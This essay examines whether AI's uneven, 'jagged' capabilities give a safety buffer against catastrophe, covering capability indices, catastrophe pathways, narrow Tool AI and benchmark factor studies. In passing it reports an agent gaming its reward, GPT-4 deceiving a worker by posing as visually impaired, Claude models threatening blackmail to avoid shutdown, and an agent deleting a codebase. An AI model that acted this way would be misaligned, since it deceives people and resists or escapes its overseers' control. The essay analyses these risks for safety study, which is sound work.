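# Is the Gap between Narrow and General AI Capabilities a Reliable Safety Buffer?

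## What the claim says and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system is competent at a single task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is a chess program, which can beat any living human player but cannot draft a letter. A general system is competent across most of the intellectual tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones. People themselves are the clearest examples. A hospital pharmacist checks prescriptions for a living, but she can also read a lease, negotiate with a supplier and plan a house move, and she can learn the hospital's new software in a week or two.

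The AI systems that worry safety researchers today are neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. They can do many things, some at an expert's level, but fail at things most people find easy. Some observers find this reassuring because they think a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI, would require general competence, which these systems lack. The buffer claim is that this lack of general competence either protects against catastrophe now or gives people time to prepare for it.

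### Jagged profiles

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. A language model produces text by repeating that prediction. Developers usually follow this training with reinforcement learning, in which the program tries something, receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developers intended. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes a program that learned to compete in a computer race. Its developers rewarded it for game points, and it went round in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish.

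That program was a simple agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents today are language models with access to tools, so they can run code or click through a website as well as answer questions. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems with one another and with people.

AI models can do well on hard benchmarks and still fail at everyday tasks. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave examples in a 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of a year earlier scored around 50% on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level questions that a web search will not answer, but they struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner also described a small shop that the AI company Anthropic set up in its office, with its language model Claude in charge as an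 agent. Claude chose the stock, set prices and took orders from staff, but it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sometimes gave customers a payment address that did not exist.

The word "jagged" entered the subject through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus a short lesson in how to instruct it. About half the consultants did 18 tasks of a kind the model could handle, and those using AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. The other half worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model. Of the consultants without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of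 those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the lesson. The two kinds of work seemed about equally hard to the consultants, and the paper calls the uneven boundary between them the "jagged technological frontier".

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, explained the idea to lay readers in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He compared the limit of AI's abilities to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others, with harder tasks lying farther from the centre. Writing a sonnet fell inside the wall, but writing a poem of exactly fifty words fell outside, because the model handles text in fragments rather than whole words. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, citing models that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.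 *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper and Karpathy granted that he might have come across it.

Examples like these go out of date quickly. In April 2025 Mollick described the best models as "Jagged AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across the board). In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, the models were superhuman in some areas and unreliable enough in others that it often took a human expert to find out which was which. Mollick still used the phrase in November 2026, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, but the weaknesses had changed. After trying Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, he judged it "almost" AGI, on a definition that covers only intellectual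 tasks a person can do with a computer. Simple errors were no longer the problem. The remaining weaknesses were harder to define, and he attributed much of the difficulty to taste and judgement.

In one test, Mollick had the model turn a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint but flagged none of them itself. In another test, it chose a research question about company registration fees, found the data, and wrote a paper that Mollick thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis after every round of criticism and never removed any. It also failed to preregister the study (publicly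 record the plan before seeing results), although he had asked it to. This is one professor's account of tasks he chose himself. He also stopped his most relevant experiment, a business the model was supposed to run for a year, before anyone could see whether it worked.

It is possible to put a number on the gap, meaning the distance between what a system does in its strong domains and what it does in its weak ones, each measured against people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose the following method. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

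z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap z at a limit such as ±3 so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the z values across all the tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below, has an index of zero. A model with a human-like pattern of strengths and weaknesses also counts as smooth, since people are better at some tasks than others too.

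Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the index with two generations of Google's Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and the researchers offer the numbers only to show the arithmetic. The mathematics baseline also comes from experts, so the older model's gap would presumably have been wider against ordinary adults.

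### Four premises, two versions

The buffer claim sounds like a single thought, but it needs several separate things to be true:

1. The breadth premise: a catastrophe requires competence across many domains.
2. The deficit premise: present systems lack some of the competence required.
3. The duration premise: the deficit will last for a useful length of time.
4. The warning premise: someone will notice the gap closing early enough to act on it.

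The first two premises are enough to support the claim that the gap provides protection now, but not that it will next year. The claim that the gap gives time to prepare requires all four premises, and it also requires somebody to use that time.

The deficit premise is harder to establish than a list of silly mistakes would suggest. The system must lack something that the catastrophe requires, and a failure at counting crossed lines may have no bearing on that. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) argues that one human skill can often predict similar skills, but that this does not hold for AI. If she is right, nobody can infer whether a model can plan an attack from its failure at a task that looks easier. Evaluators have to test that ability or a closely related one.

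The duration premise has a similar problem, because the gap can persist after the deficit has gone. Suppose one model is 3 standard deviations above the human average in its best domain and 1 below in its worst, and its successor is 5 above in its best and 1 above in its worst. The gap is 4 in both cases, but the second model is better than the average person in every domain. So evidence that AI will stay uneven is not by itself evidence that it will stay below the human average in some domains. Even Mollick, who enjoys the present state of things, is unsure how long it will last. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on his post, quotes him wondering about this "a bit anxiously".

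### How much time is enough

How long is "a useful length of time"? It depends on how fast people notice and how fast they can respond. Let C be the closing time of a weakness, counted from the first detectable sign that it is fading to the point where it no longer prevents the harm. Let D be the detection delay, which runs from that first sign until somebody with the power to act has noticed and believes it. Let R be the response time, which that person or body then needs to put protections in place. The second version of the buffer claim holds only if

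C > D + R

As a hypothetical example, suppose a malicious group can't build a weapon because no model can carry a complicated project through several weeks without expert help. In January, a model does this once in a test. Two years later, models do it routinely, so C is 24 months. The developer runs the test twice a year and takes time to decide whether the first success was a fluke, so D is 6 months. Protections take another 12 months, for a total of 18, so the developer finishes with 6 months to spare.

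If C is 12 months and everything else stays the same, the developer finishes 6 months too late. If better monitoring cut D to zero, protections would be ready just in time, at the moment the weakness disappears. But if the response is a new law that takes 24 months, no amount of monitoring helps, because R alone is twice C, and work on the law would have to begin before there is any sign.

C is measured from the first sign, so the years a weakness lasted before then do not enter the inequality, even if they make it look durable. A weakness that researchers first described five years ago may stay unchanged until the first sign and then fade within a year. C is then one year, and anyone who planned around five will have much less time than they expected.

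Morris and colleagues propose tracking capabilities to get more warning. If developers measured which capabilities were rising fastest, governments could shore up the power grid or the banks before a jump in automated hacking reached them, which would reduce D. But Morris and colleagues also say that nobody yet measures jaggedness, so the proposal cannot currently support the warning premise.

### Who draws the inference and who rejects it

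A July 2025 Brookings essay makes both versions of the claim. The first is that the gap protects us now. Because current systems are narrow, if developers fail to make them pursue the intended goals, the damage stays within particular domains, and even dire consequences are "limited in scope". The second is that the gap gives us time to prepare. The essay concludes that general intelligence looks remote, which leaves "plenty of time" to work on the goals of far more capable systems. It argues that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and that newer training methods had helped mainly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers are clear. It also cites a survey by a professional association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The essay does not dismiss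 the danger and supports continued research on it, but gives priority to more urgent problems.

The first half of this depends heavily on the word "narrow". Of the essay's examples, only the racing program that went round in circles was narrow. In another example, GPT-4 posed as a person with impaired vision during a test to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The essay also cites two Claude models that, in Anthropic's tests, sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut them down. A chess program's mistakes affect only its games because it can do nothing else, which isn't true of a system that writes code and hires people.

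The second half of the claim now looks dated. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later, Mollick described in a newsletter post a model that took an empirical study from question to draft with less than an hour of his own time. This is weak evidence, because the study was about entrepreneurship rather than AI research, no human had fully checked the paper, and the post was not a controlled comparison, but it is some evidence.

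In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a related conclusion for a different reason. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt any technology, and they want societies to use that time to build resilience. This time comes mainly from slow adoption, so societies could still have it after the gap between narrow and general AI closes. The argument may apply less to criminal groups, which can adopt tools without formal procurement.

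Morris and colleagues make a more careful version of the claim. They suggest that a very jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out complex plans across several domains on its own and would depend on people to fill in what it lacks. Such a system, they write, "arguably" poses less risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities. But they also describe a system with superhuman skill in some area and too little common sense to use it safely, which raises the risk of accidents and misuse. They leave the question of how jaggedness relates to actual harm to future experiments.

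That division between loss of control and misuse accounts for much of the disagreement. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay from a publication that covers AI, accepts that loss of control depends on AGI but denies that nearly any other risk does. An expert who wanted to build a new bioweapon would need only a model with powerful biological skills, and large-scale cyberattacks do not take general intelligence either. If progress stays uneven across skills, Transformer expects the first risks to society as a whole to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The essay does not test this claim. The bioweapon example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the expert already has considerable competence, but it does show that a person can supply the breadth a model lacks.

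The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio took a similar view in February 2026, when he launched the International AI Safety Report at a summit in New Delhi. Das reported in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio thought waiting for an AGI moment had become meaningless. Bengio said the world would have systems that are "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". He added that some dangerous capabilities might already exist, and he wanted careful scientific evaluation to find out. His view challenges the deficit premise as much as the breadth premise, because it implies that evaluators should look for specific dangerous capabilities rather than wait for general competence.

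Someone can expect the gap to last without finding it reassuring. Toner argues that jaggedness may well continue, but she warns readers who share that expectation against concluding that progress will be slow or uneventful. In her view, AI could remain uneven and still eventually surpass people at most or all things, and it could cause serious disruption well before then.

The buffer claim is different from the proposal that developers deliberately build specialised tools instead of general AI. The claim describes the current gap and predicts how long it will last, while the proposal is a course of action that somebody would have to enforce. A supporter of the proposal may well reject the duration premise, since nobody would need to maintain a gap that was sure to last. But the proposal and the claim share the breadth premise, at least for the worst outcomes. If a specialised tool for designing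 viruses is enough to cause a catastrophe, then AI being narrow will not prevent one, whether or not developers kept it narrow on purpose.

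## How much breadth a catastrophe requires

A program that designs viruses can't release one. Somebody has to get materials, do the laboratory work, avoid arrest and spread the virus. Any very large harm takes many kinds of work, which makes the breadth premise plausible. But the AI system is rarely the only participant. The premise supports the buffer claim only if the system itself must have most of the skills because nobody else will supply them.

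How broad an AI's capabilities must be to cause a catastrophe depends partly on what counts as one. Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the term for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, study worse outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. They stress that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically mean extinction, because people live far apart in different circumstances and some could adapt. An engineered pandemic could therefore reach Chin's threshold with far fewer things going wrong than extinction would require.

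### Misuse, loss of control and accident

In misuse, people use an AI system to help cause harm intentionally. In Chin's example, a malicious person uses a specialised design tool to help design, produce and release a biological weapon, so a human acts at every stage. In September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown way to make such a weapon. Chin therefore described AI's role as uplift, meaning that it makes some steps on a known path easier.

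An AI system needs to supply only the skills its users lack. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and already knew how to produce highly purified spores. Someone like that would need little help with laboratory work, and a narrow tool might supply whatever was missing. A beginner would need help with nearly everything. So the premise that a catastrophe requires broad AI capabilities may hold for beginners but fail for experts, even if both use the same system.

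People can also combine systems. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that some harmful tasks break down into subtasks that each look harmless. Someone could give these subtasks to several models, none of them competent at the whole task. Cyberattacks are different because they can happen entirely inside computers. In theory, as Chin points out, AI agents could carry one out with no human involvement. The agents would then need every skill the attack required, but these would all be software skills.

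Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The breadth premise is most convincing for this kind of catastrophe, because the system might have no human supporters and many people would try to stop it once they noticed. The abilities that matter, according to Bengio and Kankanhalli's group, are planning and acting independently, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, conducting cyberattacks, and doing AI research. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that evidence for all of these abilities was growing, but that current systems were not yet capable enough in them to cause a loss of control.

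Nobody knows exactly how much breadth would be enough. Chin observes that arguments about sudden takeovers usually leave out the concrete physical steps, which makes it hard to say which competences are necessary. People might also supply some of the competences an AI lacks. GPT-4 once got a human worker to solve a puzzle it was not supposed to pass, and a contractor who receives an ordinary-looking job has no reason to ask what it is for. Bengio and colleagues add that people may release highly independent agents on purpose, and they cite existing projects in which agents have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. An agent whose owner has released it with funds would not need to escape.

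People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one job after another to AI systems. No single system would then need to be broad, because many fairly limited ones could together take over most of the important decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems and the practical means to replace them, and the danger is that people permanently lose both.

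Accidents need the least competence. Chin distinguishes hazards that arise because a model succeeds at something people don't want from hazards that arise because it fails at something they do want. In the second case, the model's weakness causes the harm, and the system needs only enough ability for somebody to install it. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. The US securities regulator traced the fall to one very large sell order and the selling that followed by high-frequency trading algorithms, which could do nothing but trade.

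The crash was far short of a catastrophe, since nobody died and the market recovered. But it fits the theory of "normal accidents" associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, which Chin draws on. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, minor faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended. A narrow program gets its wide reach from the system somebody connects it to, such as a market or a power grid.

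A supporter of the buffer claim could reply that sensible operators won't give an unreliable system that kind of reach. Bengio and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that worries about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents. But operators do sometimes give access to systems that aren't ready for it, and they often find out afterwards. Bengio and colleagues mention one case in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

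### A chain of necessary steps

The best case for the breadth premise doesn't depend on AI being generally stupid. It grants that a system may be superhuman at many things and treats a catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If p₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first has, and so on for n steps, then the chance that the whole plan works is

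P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a plan has ten steps. The system succeeds at nine of them 95% of the time and at the tenth only 2% of the time. (These figures are invented. Nobody has measured them for a real attack, and any count of the steps is somewhat arbitrary.) Then

P = 0.95⁹ × 0.02 = 0.0126

or about 1.3%. The tenth step is the weak link. If the system became perfect at the other nine, P would rise only to 2%, because a product of probabilities can never be larger than the smallest of them. Years of spectacular progress in nine areas would change almost nothing.

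A longer chain is also less likely to succeed, even without a weak link. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all the steps succeed about 60% of the time in a chain of ten and about 8% in a chain of fifty. If every step is necessary, defenders can prevent the catastrophe by blocking any one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly hold that each step in a path to catastrophe needs its own argument, and that an exceptional score on a cognitive test can't substitute for evidence of the complete path.

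This is a good argument, but some of the links in the chain are not abilities of the AI system. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and then recovery fails. The later links depend on hospitals, governments and engineers. If they are poorly prepared, intervention and recovery are more likely to fail, even if the AI system never learns anything new. So the chain supports the claim that many things must go wrong, which is weaker than the claim that one system must be able to do many things.

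### Ways past the weak link

The same arithmetic gives very different answers after small changes to the example.

| What changes | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95⁹ × 0.02 | about 1.3% |
| The system improves at the weak step | 0.95⁹ × 0.5 | about 32% |
| A person does the weak step | 0.95⁹ × 0.9 | about 57% |
| The system makes 50 attempts | 1 − (1 − 0.0126)⁵⁰ | about 47% for at least one |

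Raising the success rate at the weak step from 2% to 50% makes the plan 25 times as likely to work, although the system still fails at that step half the time. Its profile is still jagged, because it remains far weaker there than at the other steps. The average score over the ten steps rises only from 85.7% to 90.5%, so someone monitoring the average would see modest progress while the plan's chance of success went from 1.3% to nearly a third.

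When a person takes over the weak step, the AI system doesn't improve, so a test of the model alone would still give 1.3%. To find the 57%, an evaluator would have to guess correctly which skill the model lacks and test it together with people who have that skill. This matters most for misuse, because the person wants the plan to work.

The figure for fifty attempts needs the most caution because it holds only if the attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker after a failure, and neither condition is safe to assume.

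The 47% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, so that a 2% success rate means every try has the same small chance of working. The rate could instead mean that there is a 2% chance the system has some crucial piece of knowledge, without which it will fail in the same way every time. The first attempt has a 1.3% chance of success in both cases, but in the second case the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is only about 2%. Real cases presumably lie somewhere in between. An attacker who switches to another model or changes the approach may make the attempts less alike, which would move the chance towards 47%.

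Detection can matter as much. Suppose each failure carries a chance d that the authorities catch the attacker and end the campaign. With p for the chance of success on each attempt and q = (1 − p)(1 − d), the chance of succeeding within n attempts is

S = p × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If d is 10%, the chance that one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 11%. If d is 50%, it is about 2.5%. Competent policing can therefore restore most of the protection, but that protection comes from the police, not from the AI's weaknesses. The calculation also assumes a single attacker, while the number of groups that would try depends on human behavior. If fifty unconnected groups make one attempt each, catching one of them does nothing to stop the others, and the chance returns to 47%.

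The example also allows only one try at each step. If the system can tell when it has failed at the weak step and can retry without being detected, ten tries give it an 18% chance of passing that step and about a 12% chance of completing the whole plan, again assuming the tries are independent. Retrying should be easier for steps that can be checked quickly, such as whether a piece of code runs, than for steps whose failure shows up months later.

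Correlation can also hurt defenders. Imagine two backup systems that each fail once in a hundred emergencies. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand. If both rely on the same AI model and the failures come from that model, both will fail together once in a hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this worry about essential institutions that come to share models and infrastructure. They also warn that blocking one essential step reduces the risk only on that path, so anyone making a claim about overall risk has to consider the other paths. A step is a dependable barrier only if there is no way around it, and that is much harder to establish than that a system is bad at the step.

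### When one obstacle goes

Ethan Mollick makes a similar argument about AI in ordinary work. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, he writes that a system is only as functional as its worst components, which he calls bottlenecks. In his best example, a medical research team used the language model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are unusually thorough summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days, compared with an estimated twelve work-years by traditional methods, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. Although these limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors, they meant a person still had to finish the job.

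The example can support either side. One minor inability was enough to prevent full automation, which is consistent with the chain argument. But with one expert handling the exceptions, twelve work-years of work took two days, and someone planning harm would also have no reason to insist on full automation.

Mollick borrows a second idea from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes found that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a "reverse salient", after the part of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. Solving it can let the whole system advance quickly. Mollick's example is making slides. For over a year, AI models could read documents and summarise them well, but they had to build slides by writing computer code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image generator good enough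 to draw a whole slide, including the text. The intellectually demanding part of the work had not changed, but AI could suddenly make slides in almost any style, along with other kinds of visual document.

Suppose ten different plans all depend on the same weak step, and each has nine other steps that succeed 95% of the time. Raising the weak step's success rate from 2% to 50% would raise each plan's chance of success from 1.3% to 32%. Evaluators tracking the plans separately would see ten dangers arrive in the same month. Mollick also expects little warning, because AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. He thinks this is why mathematics improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. This weakens the warning premise, because the more clearly a weakness limits a system, the more reason its developer has to remove it. A system whose one great strength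 was AI research could speed this up by helping to remove its successors' weaknesses.

Mollick's evidence is a handful of examples from office work, where a mistake such as a misspelt word on a slide is merely embarrassing. But a mistake in a long covert operation may end it. Mollick expects many sudden advances rather than one breakthrough that puts AI ahead of people at everything, and he says that each advance so far has left new areas where the work needs a person.

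### Keeping a system narrow on purpose

If catastrophe requires breadth, developers could withhold it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, bases a policy on this. He separates three properties that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" runs together:

- autonomy, or independence of action
- generality, or breadth of scope and adaptability
- intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks

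On Aguirre's account, AI systems in early 2025 might have one or two of these three properties. They could be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. People have all three, and he thinks this combination makes them so effective and so different from software. He sees the greatest danger in machines that combine the three at or above the level of the best humans. He therefore wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks the full combination and people can control it.

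The Singapore Consensus adopts his scheme. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in one domain but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car that beat every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but Bengio and colleagues judge that it would still pose a "negligible loss-of-control risk due to low generality". The breadth premise is most defensible in this case, because however well the car drives, it has no means of persuading an engineer or renting a server.

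But the judgement covers only loss of control. If a protein tool is easy to control, a malicious user can control it easily too. Bengio and colleagues' own discussion of cars suggests that low generality doesn't rule out accidents either. A car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe on a road full of other self-driving cars, because those cars behave differently from human drivers.

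Today's main systems are already general, so developers would have to remove abilities to make them narrower. The Singapore Consensus lists "machine unlearning" as a way to do this. Developers suppress a model's abilities in a chosen area, such as knowledge of biological hazards, which also prevents some legitimate uses. The suppression is fragile. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), anyone can train it further. The best unlearning methods that Bengio and colleagues describe withstand only a few hundred steps of training by someone trying to undo them. Filtering the material out before the model first learns it works better. In one experiment they cite, this made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological hazards later as methods applied after the initial training. Even if the removal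 lasts, it takes away only a step in particular routes to catastrophe. A model that knows no virology but can still write code, plan and negotiate is far more general than a self-driving car.

A more basic objection is that useful systems tend to become broad. Aguirre himself notes that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by replacing workers, and that governments fear a rival will build broad systems first. Replacing workers favors breadth because a job usually involves many kinds of task. Mollick's bottlenecks add a more ordinary pressure, since each customer complaint about something a system can't do is a reason to extend it. Bengio and colleagues concede that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Combining narrow tools can also produce breadth. Aguirre expects people to join the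 tools he proposes into sophisticated systems, and he relies on human oversight to keep those systems safe.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, predicts that a thousand specialised networks would outperform one general system with the same data and computing power. On this view, people would prove that general AI was possible and then not bother with it. So far, the largest developers have pursued general systems, which Aguirre described in 2025 as their stated goal. The essay also argues that a network that stops learning once it is in use cannot carry out a plan with several stages, because it can't keep track of which steps it has finished. Developers have worked around this by giving agents external memory.

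So a policy of keeping AI narrow has to work against the market. Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, which he thinks governments can enforce because only a few manufacturers make the specialised hardware. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, even if the developers weren't careless, and shield those who build more limited systems. The cap would restrict how capable any system can become, however broad or narrow, while the liability rule would make it expensive to combine the three properties. Neither would help much against misuse of a specialised tool that fell below the limits.

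### Access and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to how this argument measures danger. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation as well as on skill. On this view, a system could become competent in every domain and still be unable to cause a catastrophe because it lacked, for example, money or passwords.

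Narayanan and Kapoor set out the reasoning in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They argue that many steps separate an increase in capability from its effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, so people can intervene at many points. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, and an AI that improved its own design would still face them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the same answer to the fear that AI research could remove every obstacle. Narayanan made the case again in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

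*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, summarises one of them as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Mollick expects sudden jumps in what AI can do, but both views may be right where the remaining obstacle is an institution. In Mollick's example of drug discovery, AI might produce ten times as many promising drugs, but clinical trials would still have to recruit patients and wait for results. If the last obstacle is technical, as it was with slides, the effect follows almost immediately.

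In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 Persuasion interview, Narayanan said that many bottlenecks stand between capability and impact, good or bad, "especially" for anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful out of it. Criminal groups avoid some of these bottlenecks, and a person misusing AI may already have the access that the AI lacks.

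External limits also last only as long as people maintain them. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. Bengio and colleagues report that anyone can now easily get an agent that operates a whole computer, often with access to private files or email. Each such permission gives a system some power without making it more capable.

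Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must cross certain capability thresholds to have a large effect, though crossing them isn't always enough. They want to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that detects when agents cross these thresholds. They accept that each crossing would be a harder test of their belief that the other barriers will hold.

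## What statistics on test scores show about general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and suggested that a single general ability explained it. If language models follow the same pattern, the case for the buffer is weaker, because whatever improves a model's strong skills may also improve its weak ones.

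### How to look for a general factor

Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means scores on the two benchmarks rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

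If most correlations are strongly positive, a single number for each model can reproduce much of the table. Principal component analysis, a common way to find it, calculates a weighted sum

G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first test, w₁ is the weight of that test, and K is the number of tests. G is the first principal component. The method picks the weights that spread the models out as much as possible along G, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. G's share of the total variance shows how much of the variation in scores it captures. A dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests is a general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share for human tests at 40–60%.

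The share depends partly on how many tests there are. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, then

share = r + (1 − r)/K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance with five tests but only 51% with forty. A study with few tests will therefore tend to report a stronger general factor, even if its tests are no more strongly correlated.

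### What the studies found

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac thought this factor reflected achievement, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published a related method the same year, but they wanted to predict performance. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that Ruan and colleagues replaced size with a few capability numbers, which they extracted from benchmark scores by principal component analysis. They used these numbers to predict scores on other tasks and called the resulting formulas observational scaling laws.

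Later studies also found one dominant dimension in test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In Krakauer's study, the first component accounted for 90%, but only 19 models had scores on all five tests.

The lowest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and uses estimates for missing results. The first component captured about half the variance in scores. The second was barely larger than random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

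Epoch AI also compared how models rank on about 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as a second mathematics test would. This is evidence against the view that AI is a collection of unrelated narrow skills.

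### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once every good model gets nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the expected score of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
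- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which says how sharply scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In Ho and colleagues' results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula would predict scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

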